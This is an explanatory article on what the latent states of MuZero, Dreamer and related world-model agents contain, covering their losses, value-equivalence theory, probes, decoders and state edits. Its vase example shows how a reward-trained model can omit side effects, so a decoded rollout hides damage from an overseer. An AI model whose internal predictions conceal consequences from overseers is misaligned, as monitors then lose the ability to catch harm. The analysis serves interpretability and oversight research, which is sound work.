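# Interpretability of latent states in MuZero and Dreamer-style world models

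## How do MuZero and Dreamer build a world model and use it?

MuZero and Dreamer are families of reinforcement-learning agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to decide how to act. DeepMind introduced MuZero in 2019 as the successor to AlphaZero, its program for Go, chess and shogi. Danijar Hafner and co-workers began the Dreamer series the same year, and it now has four versions. In both families, the model makes predictions from latent states, which are vectors of numbers learned during training, with no meaning assigned by a designer.

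Interpretability researchers ask what these agents' latent state vectors contain, whether the futures computed from them match the real environment, and whether a person could use the vectors to check or correct the agent. The answers depend a good deal on how a system trains its latent states and how it uses them, and MuZero and Dreamer differ in both respects.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state, for instance a position on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward to expect from it, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023),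 in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ as

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi,\, s_0=s\Big].$$

Learning a policy from real interaction alone often requires a great deal of interaction, and on a robot or a car each attempt takes time and may be dangerous. A world model is a learned network that predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts, so the agent can try out actions in the model first. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) reserves "trajectory" for a sequence of events in the real environment and "rollout" for a sequence that the model generates.

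An encoded state is a latent state that the agent computes from real observations. An unrolled state is one that the dynamics model predicts from an earlier latent state and an action, without a new observation. Feeding the dynamics model its own output along with a series of actions produces a rollout. He et al. write $z_t^k$ for a latent state, where $t$ is the real time step at which the agent last encoded an observation and $k$ is the number of steps taken inside the model since then. So $z_{10}^3$ is a prediction about time 13 from what the agent had observed by time 10, while $z_{13}^0$ is the encoded state for time 13. Whether these two vectors resemble each other depends on the training objective and on how well the training worked.

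### MuZero's networks and its search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero out of three networks:

- The representation network $h$ turns recent observations into a latent state. In Go its input is the last 8 board positions. In Atari video games it is the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them.
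- The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy prior, which is a set of action probabilities that the network proposes before any search.

MuZero chooses each action by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time.

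1. **Encode.** $h$ computes a latent state from the current observations. This is the root of the tree, and the only encoded state in it.
2. **Select.** Starting at the root, the search follows the highest-scoring action at each node until it comes to an action that it has not yet tried from that node.
3. **Expand.** $g$ computes the reward and the latent state that follow from this untried action. The new latent state becomes a new node.
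4. **Evaluate.** $f$ computes the value and the policy prior of the new node.
5. **Back up.** The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end, with discounting, and uses the sums to update a running average $Q$ for each action on the path. It also adds one to each of these actions' visit counts $N$.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one simulation. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. For example, if a path has two actions with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, a value of 10 at the last node and a discount of 0.997, the back-up gives an estimate at the root of $0 + 0.997\times 1 + 0.997^2\times 10 \approx 10.94$.

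After the last simulation, MuZero uses the visit counts at the root to pick the action to take in the environment. The probability of action $a$ is proportional to $N(a)^{1/T}$, so a lower temperature $T$ favours the most visited action more strongly. If one of two actions has three visits and the other has one, MuZero picks the first with probability 75% at $T=1$ and about 99% at $T=0.25$. In Atari training, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.25 in stages.

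AlphaZero ran much the same search with a perfect simulator of the game, so every node in its tree was a board a person could inspect. Every node in MuZero's tree is a vector, which need not correspond to a board. MuZero filters out illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves and continue after the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on training to make this harmless. The policy prior soon learns to avoid moves that never occur in the training games, and the value network learns to output the same value for every step after the end. This works well for play, but a method that translates nodes into boards may encounter nodes that have no correct translation.

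The score in step 2 determines which futures the search looks at. For an action $a$ at a given node it is

$$Q_a+c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N_a},$$

where $Q_a$ is the action's running average, $P_a$ is the probability that the policy prior gives it, $N_a$ is its visit count, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all actions at that node together. The left-hand term favours actions that have looked good so far. The other term favours actions that the policy prior recommends, and it shrinks as the search visits them. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 visits. Where a game's scores have no fixed range, MuZero first rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

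Suppose a node has two actions. Action A has $Q=0.5$, $P=0.8$ and 3 visits. Action B has $Q=0.6$, $P=0.2$ and 1 visit. The total is 4 visits, whose square root is 2, and with $c=1.25$ the scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.5+1.25\times0.8\times\tfrac{2}{4}=1.0 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.6+1.25\times0.2\times\tfrac{2}{2}=0.85.$$

The search picks A although B has the higher estimated value. If A's average stays at 0.5, A also wins the next two selections before B overtakes it, with a score of 0.93 against 0.88. The values mostly determine the visit counts when there are enough simulations, but with few simulations the policy prior strongly affects the counts and therefore the action. An explanation of a MuZero move that mentions only predicted futures and their values can therefore leave out much of the cause. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested Atari agents with a single simulation per move,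 which amounts to following the policy prior alone, and they still performed well.

### What MuZero's training asks of the latent state

MuZero trains all three networks together on stretches of recorded play. It encodes the observations at one time step $t$ and then applies $g$ for $K=5$ steps, using the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the outputs with what happened:

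$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward $r$ with the observed reward $u$. The value term compares the predicted value $v$ with a target $z$ (here a number, unlike the latent state $z_t^k$ above). In board games, this target is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next several observed rewards plus a value that the search computed at the end of that stretch. The policy term compares the policy prior $p$ with the visit counts $\pi$ that the search produced at that time step, so the network learns to predict directly what the search needed many simulations to find. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

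No term in the loss requires the latent state to resemble the environment. The output of $h$ need not contain enough information to redraw the board, and the loss never compares an unrolled state with the encoded state for the same moment. A model could store two quite different vectors for one position, one from observation and one from prediction, without penalty as long as both gave the right rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this freedom, writing that there are no "other constraints on the semantics of state" and that the agent can in effect invent whatever internal rules make for the most accurate planning. This aim is called value equivalence, which means that the model should yield correct values for given policies, even if it gets other things wrong.

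### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's world model is based on the one in PlaNet, an earlier agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into a deterministic part and a stochastic part. According to the paper, a purely deterministic model predicts only one future even where several are possible, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. A purely stochastic model samples randomly at each step, which makes it hard to retain information over many steps. In PlaNet's experiments, both parts were crucial for good planning.

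DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, keeps this structure:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{deterministic part:}\quad & h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $h_t$ is a vector that serves as memory (unrelated to MuZero's network $h$), $a$ is an action and $x_t$ is the current observation. The posterior and the prior are both probability distributions over the stochastic part, but only the posterior has access to the observation. For example, when an agent in a maze is about to turn a corner, the prior spreads its probability over the rooms that might lie around the corner. Once the image of the room arrives, the posterior concentrates on one of them. An encoded state in Dreamer is thus $h_t$ together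 with a sample from the posterior, while an unrolled state uses a sample from the prior instead.

Several small networks, known as heads, take the combined state as input. One predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the observation, typically an image. Training minimises the errors of all these heads, along with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. This divergence enters the loss twice. One term, with weight 1, pulls the prior towards the posterior, which teaches the model to predict. The other, with weight 0.1, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the encoded states easier to predict.

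Unlike MuZero's objective, Dreamer's therefore requires the latent state to carry enough information to reconstruct the image, and predicted states to agree with encoded ones. But DreamerV3 switches off the divergence terms whenever they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so it does not penalize small mismatches. The comparison also spans only one step, because each prior starts from a state that already includes the previous observation. The PlaNet paper notes that a model of limited capacity trained on one-step predictions is generally not the best at predicting many steps ahead. It proposed an additional multi-step loss, although the final PlaNet agent did well without it.

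The DreamerV3 paper tested which training signals matter most for the latent state. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from influencing the representation, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Later work has replaced the image decoder with other targets. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues trained a variant called NE-Dreamer to predict the encoder's output for the next image instead of the image itself. It matched DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and did much better on four navigation tasks that require memory. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also avoids reconstruction.

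### Two meanings of "planning in latent space"

Dreamer uses its world model to train two more networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value. Each imagined rollout starts from an encoded state of past experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and these two steps repeat up to a horizon of 16 steps. The critic's estimate accounts for rewards beyond the horizon. The actor learns to take actions that lead to high returns in these rollouts, and the critic learns to predict those returns.

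When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it normally does no search. The DreamerV3 paper describes sampling an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". Dreamer no longer predicts futures at this stage, but it must keep running the encoder and the deterministic part of the world model, because they supply the latent state that the actor takes as input. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls the world model unnecessary after training.

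"Planning in latent space" means different things in MuZero and Dreamer. MuZero builds a tree of unrolled states before each move, and this tree helps determine the move. Dreamer unrolls states to produce training data. A trained Dreamer agent's model can still generate a rollout to be decoded into a video, but the agent didn't use that rollout to choose its action. The video shows what the model predicts, which may not be what the actor bases its choice on.

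Some agents in the Dreamer family also run their world model forward at decision time, as MuZero does. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, had no policy network and searched over action sequences at every step. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added rollouts at decision time to DreamerV3 to adjust the agent's estimate of the present state.

### Related systems and current designs

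Much of the later evidence comes from two other systems. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is an agent for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and has no decoder. Before each action, it samples many action sequences, rolls them out in latent space and improves the best ones. LeWorldModel (LeWM; Maes and colleagues) learns from recorded images and actions, without reward. It plans by searching for actions whose rollout ends near the encoded state of a goal image.

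| System | Training targets | Does the loss compare unrolled with encoded states? | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | No | Tree search |
| DreamerV3 | Image, reward, continuation | Yes, as distributions, one step ahead | Actor network, no search |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, value, next latent state | Yes, over several steps | Search over action sequences |
| LeWM | Next latent state | Yes, one step ahead | Search for a route to a goal image |

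If a loss only compares predicted with encoded states, a model can make every prediction perfect by mapping all observations to the same vector. LeWM avoids this collapse with a second loss term that pushes the encoded states towards a Gaussian distribution. In TD-MPC2, the loss also includes reward and value predictions, which would be poor if all latent states were identical.

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM are current research standards. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, October 2026) uses them to represent the state of the art, and *world2vec* (2026) compares its own model with the same three. Recent work also builds on MuZero's 2019 design. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses MuZero's three functions and latent tree search in a planner that sets subgoals, and *TransZero* (2025) replaces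 the recurrent dynamics network with a transformer so that it can expand whole subtrees in parallel.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which makes the same change on a larger scale, replacing the recurrent state-space model with a transformer of 1.6 billion parameters. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a set of vectors, and the transformer predicts the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. The model first learns to predict video, then learns to predict actions and rewards for given tasks. Finally, reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts improves the policy while the transformer stays fixed. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game. It was the first agent trained only on recordings to obtain diamonds, which it did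 in 0.7% of hour-long test episodes.

Dreamer 4's switch to a transformer changes what interpretability researchers have to study. DreamerV3 condenses the past into one vector $h_t$, whereas the Minecraft version of Dreamer 4 represents each frame with 256 vectors and has a context of up to 192 frames, about 9.6 seconds of play. Most published analyses cover the older design, and it is an open question how far their findings apply to the transformer.

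### Decoders, probes and state edits

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a latent state contains. The easiest to inspect is a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into an observation such as an image or a board. DreamerV3 includes one. For a system without one, researchers can train a decoder afterwards without changing the agent, as Bredis and colleagues did with NE-Dreamer purely for analysis. Decoding unrolled states also lets a person watch a predicted future. Given five real images and a list of actions, DreamerV3 can generate 45 further frames of a maze or a walking robot. However, a decoder learns what typical observations look like, so it may fill in plausible detail that the latent state does not hold. It also gives every part of the image equal prominence, whether or not the agent's behaviour depends on it.

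A probe is a small model trained to predict one known variable, such as the angle of a pole, from frozen latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used probes with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They trained them on 80% of their recorded episodes, tested them on the rest, and compared the errors with those of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. If a probe beats the control on unseen episodes, the latent state carries information about the variable. If it doesn't, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for the probe. When the researchers scrambled the true state of a simulated cart and pole with an invertible nonlinear function, which destroys no information, linear probes did poorly but nonlinear ones still recovered everything.

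Even when a probe on encoded states succeeds, it does not test the dynamics model. In another of these simulations, the researchers added noise to the dynamics alone, and the agent's reward fell while probe accuracy stayed perfect. A successful probe also does not show whether the agent uses the information the probe finds.

A state edit, a deliberate change to a latent state, can test whether the networks use the information encoded there. If a researcher shifts the part of the vector that seems to encode a ball's position, and the predicted future and chosen action shift accordingly, then the networks do use that part. Benfeghoul and colleagues edited DreamerV3's states to make its predictions less uncertain. At each decision, they rolled the model forward, measured the uncertainty of the imagined future, and moved $h_t$ in the direction that reduced it, with a penalty for moving far from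 the original estimate. On 3D navigation tasks, this improved both the reconstructed images and the agent's score without any retraining. Staying close to the original estimate also matters for interpretability, because an edit can produce a vector unlike any the networks were trained on, and their response to it may reveal little about how they work on ordinary ones.

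## Must a model trained to predict reward represent the whole environment?

In theory, a model trained to predict reward does not have to represent the whole environment. If a variable affects none of the rewards, values and policies in MuZero's loss, the latent state can omit it, or the variable can evolve incorrectly in a rollout, without hurting the agent's performance. How much the latent state can omit depends on which policies the values cover, whether a variable ever affects reward, and what other losses the designers add.

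### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from how a planner uses a model. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the planner repeatedly applies the policy's Bellman operator. This operator takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and returns the expected immediate reward plus the discounted $v$ of the next state:

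$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;S'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\big[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward function and $p$ gives the probability of each next state. Repeated application of the operator converges to the policy's value function $v_\pi$ from any starting function.

A learned model $\tilde m$ has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and therefore its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. If two models produce the same updates, this kind of planner cannot tell them apart. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, the models that are value equivalent to the environment are

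$$\mathcal{M}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\ \text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal{V}\}.$$

Each added policy or function is another condition a model must meet, so the class of models that meet them all can only shrink. With enough conditions, only the true environment is left. To see why, let $v$ be 1 in one state and 0 in all others. Its Bellman update is the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the probability of moving to that state. A model with correct rewards can match this update for every action only if it also has the correct probabilities of moving to that state. Matching the updates for one such function per state therefore determines the whole transition table.

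Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast this happens. If the rewards are known, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk)$ degrees of freedom in the transition probabilities, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In a grid world with 104 squares and 4 actions, using one policy per action, each additional function lowers the bound by 416, so it reaches zero with 104 functions.

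"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that a network of limited size should use its capacity on what planning needs rather than on modeling the whole environment. In two grid-like games and a pole-balancing task, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. The omissions that make such a model hard to interpret are part of the reason for using it.

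### Proper value equivalence

A planner has little use for arbitrary functions like the one that is 1 in a single state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that the model give each policy its correct value:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi\}.$$

The infinity sign refers to applying the Bellman operator infinitely many times, which turns any starting function into a value function. This class generally contains many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy, and planning with any of them then gives an optimal policy for the real environment. To see why, suppose the model's best policy were worse in the real environment than the true best policy. The model has the correct values for both, so the true best policy would have the higher value in the model too, which contradicts the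 assumption that the other policy was the model's best.

A model that is accurate for every deterministic policy is enough. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because the omitted policy might be the only optimal one.

Models in this class can get values right even when they predict impossible moves. Grimm and colleagues trained some on the 104-square grid world, where the agent moves up, down, left or right and earns a reward in one corner. They plotted rollouts from one of the trained models, chosen at random, and found many diagonal moves, which the environment does not allow. The values were still right because the errors balanced out.

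In another example from their proofs, the environment is a ring of states, and the only action moves the agent to the next one. In the model, every state instead leads back to itself and gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)v_\pi(s)$ at each step. Since $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total is exactly $v_\pi(s)$, so the model gets every value right even though its state never changes. MuZero's separate reward loss would rule out this model whenever the real rewards vary around the ring.

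### A vase that the reward ignores

Proposition 3 of the 2021 paper deals with irrelevant variables. Suppose the state splits into two parts, $s=(x,y)$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Then a model can give $y$ any dynamics and still belong to $\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi)$. The proof constructs a model that copies the environment's rewards and the behaviour of $x$, but sets $y$ to the same fixed value after every step. The environment's true values also satisfy this model's Bellman equation, so every policy in $\Pi$ has the same values in the model as in the environment.

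For example, suppose a robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer. Delivery gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, all other rewards are zero, and $\gamma=0.9$. The short route takes two steps and goes through a living room, where the robot knocks over a vase as it enters. The long route takes three steps and avoids the room. Let $x$ be the robot's location and $y$ be whether the vase is intact. Model A tracks both. Model B has the same rewards and movements but predicts that the vase is intact after every step.

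| Route | Rewards | Value at the depot in both models | Vase at the end, model A | Vase at the end, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0, 10 | $0.9\times10=9$ | Broken | Intact |
| Long | 0, 0, 10 | $0.9^2\times10=8.1$ | Intact | Intact |

A planner chooses the short route with either model, but an overseer who decoded model B's rollout would see an undamaged vase at the end, even though the route breaks it.

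The stricter 2020 definition can distinguish the two models. Let $v$ be 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. For the step into the living room, the Bellman update is $0+0.9\times1=0.9$ in model A and 0 in model B. Proper value equivalence doesn't require the models to agree on this update as long as the policies ignore the vase, because the policies' value functions then don't depend on whether it is broken.

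That condition on the policies matters because model B can be wrong about a policy that reacts to the vase. If a robot takes the short route but stops for good as soon as the vase is broken, it never delivers, so its true value at the depot is 0, but model B predicts 9. A model has to track the vase to value this policy correctly. The same holds if shards on the floor slow the robot down later, because $y$ then affects $x$. In the original example, however, an optimal policy has no reason to react to the vase, and a planner with model B still finds an optimal policy.

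Grimm and colleagues take the state as given and ask only about the model's dynamics. MuZero learns its encoder too, so the vase can disappear even earlier. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, define what an encoder $\phi$ must preserve for optimal values. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. The condition is

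$$\phi(h_i)=\phi(h_j)\ \Rightarrow\ Q^*(h_i,a)=Q^*(h_j,a)\ \text{ for every action } a.$$

Two histories may share a latent state only if their optimal action values agree. A history with a broken vase and one with an intact vase meet this condition when the robot is in the same place in both. If the encoder merges them, no probe or decoder can recover the difference.

Predicting the reward at every step is a stricter requirement than predicting the total. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, describes latent states that give the correct expected rewards for any starting state and any sequence of actions, so they do not depend on a particular policy. MuZero's reward loss imposes only part of this requirement, because it covers five steps along actions that the agent took. Even the full requirement would not distinguish models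 A and B in the vase example, because they predict the same rewards on every route.

So theory doesn't guarantee that a variable ignored by the reward can be recovered from a value-equivalent model. A probe for the vase can fail even if the probe is sound and the agent is well trained. This is a problem for oversight, because the variables that designers forgot to include in the reward, such as damage to property, are often ones an overseer would want to monitor. But the theory doesn't require a network to discard such variables. A large network may keep a lot of information it doesn't need, and only experiments on trained agents can show how much.

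### What a low MuZero loss guarantees

Schrittwieser and colleagues published MuZero before either paper on value equivalence, and the connection came afterwards. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues conjectured that MuZero works well because it trains on many action sequences and many outputs, which may cover most of the policies and functions that planning needs. The 2021 paper proves something narrower. It uses a simplified version of MuZero's loss, $\ell(s_t)$, which keeps the value and reward terms and drops the policy term. For the policy $\pi$ that generated the data, Grimm and colleagues show that

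$$\big\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\big\rVert^2\ \le\ C\cdot\mathbb{E}[\ell(S_t)].$$

The left-hand side measures the error in the values when the learned model replaces the environment for $K$ steps, averaged over states according to how often $\pi$ visits them. If the loss reaches zero, this error is also zero.

The derivation assumes squared errors, whereas MuZero predicts a distribution over value bins and trains it with cross-entropy. It also assumes that the search's value estimates equal the network's own, that states are drawn from the long-run distribution of $\pi$, and that the value network's error in any state is at most $g$ times its average error, for some fixed $g$.

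The constant $C$ can be large. The paper's formula gives about 4,800 for a discount of 0.997, five unrolled steps, value targets that include ten observed rewards, and $g=1$ (the most favourable case). An average loss of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the typical value error is below about 7. The result shows that MuZero's loss has the right minimum, but it guarantees little about a model with some remaining error.

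A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only one policy. Optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies, and MuZero's search exists to try actions that the current policy might not take. How wrong the values become for other policies has to be measured. As a partial remedy, Grimm and colleagues stored up to 128 past policies with their value functions and trained the model to give correct values for those policies too. On 57 Atari games this raised the median score, and a paired test across games gave $p=0.044$.

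MuZero's dynamics network outputs one next latent state even when chance makes several possible. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a deterministic model can still get the expected value of the next state right under continuity conditions. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The model can predict a latent state worth 5. It need not resemble either outcome, and could even encode an unrelated situation that happens to be worth 5, in which case decoding it would show something that cannot happen next.

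Switching to a model that samples its next state does not automatically solve this. Voelcker and colleagues show that the usual value loss then equals the squared error of the average value plus the variance of the sampled values. Training therefore favours models with too little randomness, whose rollouts could make the future look more certain than it is. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance from several samples and subtracting it.

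### When predicting costs recovers the full state

There are also settings where a scalar signal is enough to recover everything. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, analyse a MuZero-style learner on a classic problem from control theory. The state $x$ changes linearly with Gaussian noise, the agent sees only noisy linear measurements $y$, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the action $u$:

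$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t.$$

If all the matrices are known, the optimal solution estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies a linear controller to the estimate. The learner knows none of them except $R$, and never tries to predict a measurement. It proceeds as follows:

1. It takes random actions and records measurements, actions and costs.
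2. It fits a quadratic function that predicts the total cost over the next several steps from recent history.
3. It factors the fitted matrix to obtain a linear encoder from history to latent state.
4. It learns the dynamics by predicting the total cost from one step later, as MuZero does, and then computes a controller for the learned model.

The encoder provably approaches the Kalman filter's estimate, up to a change of coordinates. The controller's excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the recording.

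This seems to contradict the vase example, but the theorem has an assumption that excludes the vase. The first part of the work, which Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published under the same title, calls it cost observability. For a state with $d$ dimensions, the 2026 version requires

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}(A^t)^\top Q\,A^t\ \succeq\ \mu^2 I\quad\text{for some }\mu>0,$$

which means that any nonzero state, left alone and without noise, produces some cost within $d$ steps. Take a cart with position $p$ and velocity $q$, where the next position is $0.9p+q$, the next velocity is $0.9q$ and the cost is $p^2$. At $p=0$ and $q=1$ the present cost is zero, but the next one is 1. The two-step total, $p^2+(0.9p+q)^2$, is zero only if both numbers are. Predicting costs over several steps therefore reveals the velocity, although the cost never mentions it. Now add a third number for the wobble of a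 vase that affects neither $p$ nor $q$. It appears in no cost at any horizon, so the assumption fails and the costs contain no information about it.

Whether the model must represent a variable therefore depends on whether that variable ever affects reward. Most chess pieces can affect who wins, so representing them helps a model predict value well. Outside games, many things people care about may never affect reward. The theorem also assumes linear dynamics, a stable system and actions that can push the state in every direction, none of which holds for a typical MuZero environment.

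The 2026 analysis identifies a problem that also affects probes. In its standard coordinates, the predicted total cost depends only on the length of the latent vector, so rotating the vector doesn't change the cost. For example, $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$ both have squared length 25. Training that fits the encoder and the one-step prediction separately can leave them in different coordinates. A probe that reads the first coordinate would then return 3 for the encoded state and −4 for the unrolled state, though both describe the same situation. Tian and colleagues fix this by fitting a matrix that aligns the two sets of coordinates. They note that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting costs several steps ahead.

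### What consistency and reconstruction losses add

Designers can also add losses that force the latent state to represent more of the environment. The table lists what each training signal would guarantee if the model satisfied it perfectly.

| Training signal | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one policy | Correct totals for that policy | Other policies, and variables with no effect on value |
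| Reward at each step | Correct rewards for the actions covered | Variables with no effect on reward |
| Next latent state | Unrolled states agree with encoded ones | What the encoded states contain |
| Current image | The encoded state contains what is visible | Hidden variables, and the accuracy of rollouts |
| Next observation | Correct odds for what the agent will see next | Variables that never affect an observation |

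Ni and colleagues prove that a latent state that predicts rewards and next observations, and that the agent can update from each new observation, also predicts its own next latent state. They also prove that a latent state that predicts rewards and its own next latent state is sufficient for optimal values, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as a route to value equivalence. Neither implication holds in reverse. In Ni and colleagues' classification, MuZero meets only the conditions for value and reward. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero with a consistency loss, also predicts its next latent state, and methods in the line of PlaNet and Dreamer reconstruct observations as well.

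A consistency loss does not force a model to represent the vase. If the encoder records the vase, the loss penalises model B for predicting that it stays intact. But a latent state that contains only the robot's location also satisfies the loss perfectly, because the location is enough to predict both the next location and the reward.

In random environments, the consistency loss can also conflict with the value loss. Voelcker and colleagues point out that a deterministic model trained for consistency with squared error predicts the average of the possible next encoded states. This average has the right value only if value is a linear function of the latent state, plus a constant. Suppose the next latent state is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the value is $10z^2$. Both outcomes have a value of 10, but their average, 0, has a value of 0. The consistency loss can still be necessary in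 practice. On simulated humanoid tasks, they found that one value-based model loss achieved little without it.

Of these losses, only reconstruction requires the encoded state to include the vase just because it is visible. The pressure to include it may be slight, since a vase of 3 by 3 pixels makes up about 0.2% of a 64 by 64 image. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) describes the opposite problem, that a model may use its limited capacity on details irrelevant to action. Kim also stresses that predicting observations well does not ensure good control, because the latent state may lack distinctions that affect reward but not what the agent sees.

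A model can reconstruct the present image well and still predict the future poorly. Suppose DreamerV3's prior gives even odds on whether a vase will break, and the posterior is then certain of the outcome. The KL divergence between them is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. If the rest of the prediction is nearly perfect, the total stays below the loss's threshold of 1 nat, so training does not improve the odds.

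The model may also fail to retain information about objects that are out of view. Once the robot has left the living room, the decoder can reconstruct the image without any information about the vase. Encoding that the vase is broken lowers the loss only if the robot returns and the vase reappears within the same training sequence.

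## What can be read from MuZero's latent states?

Researchers have recovered car positions, Go boards and video-game characters from MuZero's latent states. Most of the clear results come from encoded states, or from agents trained to be decodable. Unrolled states, which make up the search tree below the root, are harder to read.

### A latent space small enough to draw

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb the right-hand hill. Position and velocity fully describe the car's situation, but the latent state had four numbers. They plotted it using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, according to a blog post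 by de Vries and Voskuil.

At the start of training, the encoded states were crowded together, and they spread out as the agent learned. The researchers then used the trained network to encode a grid of MountainCar positions and velocities. The grid was still recognizable as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. MuZero's loss has no term for position or velocity, but theory would predict this result because the encoder receives both as input and both affect how soon the car can reach the top. MountainCar's states contain nothing irrelevant to reward, so the experiment cannot show whether MuZero discards such information.

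The encoder also rearranged the grid by value. A car just fast enough to reach the top and one slightly too slow are neighbours on the grid, but the slower car has to roll back and gather speed again, so it needs many more steps. MuZero's encoder placed such neighbours far apart, with low-value states towards one side of the plot and high-value states towards the other. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the latent space groups states that are "dynamically close", meaning that the car can get from one to the other quickly. They acknowledge that in MountainCar such states also have similar values, because there is one starting region and one goal. The simpler explanation is that training on values sorted the states by value. A task with two distant goals of equal value could distinguish the two explanations.

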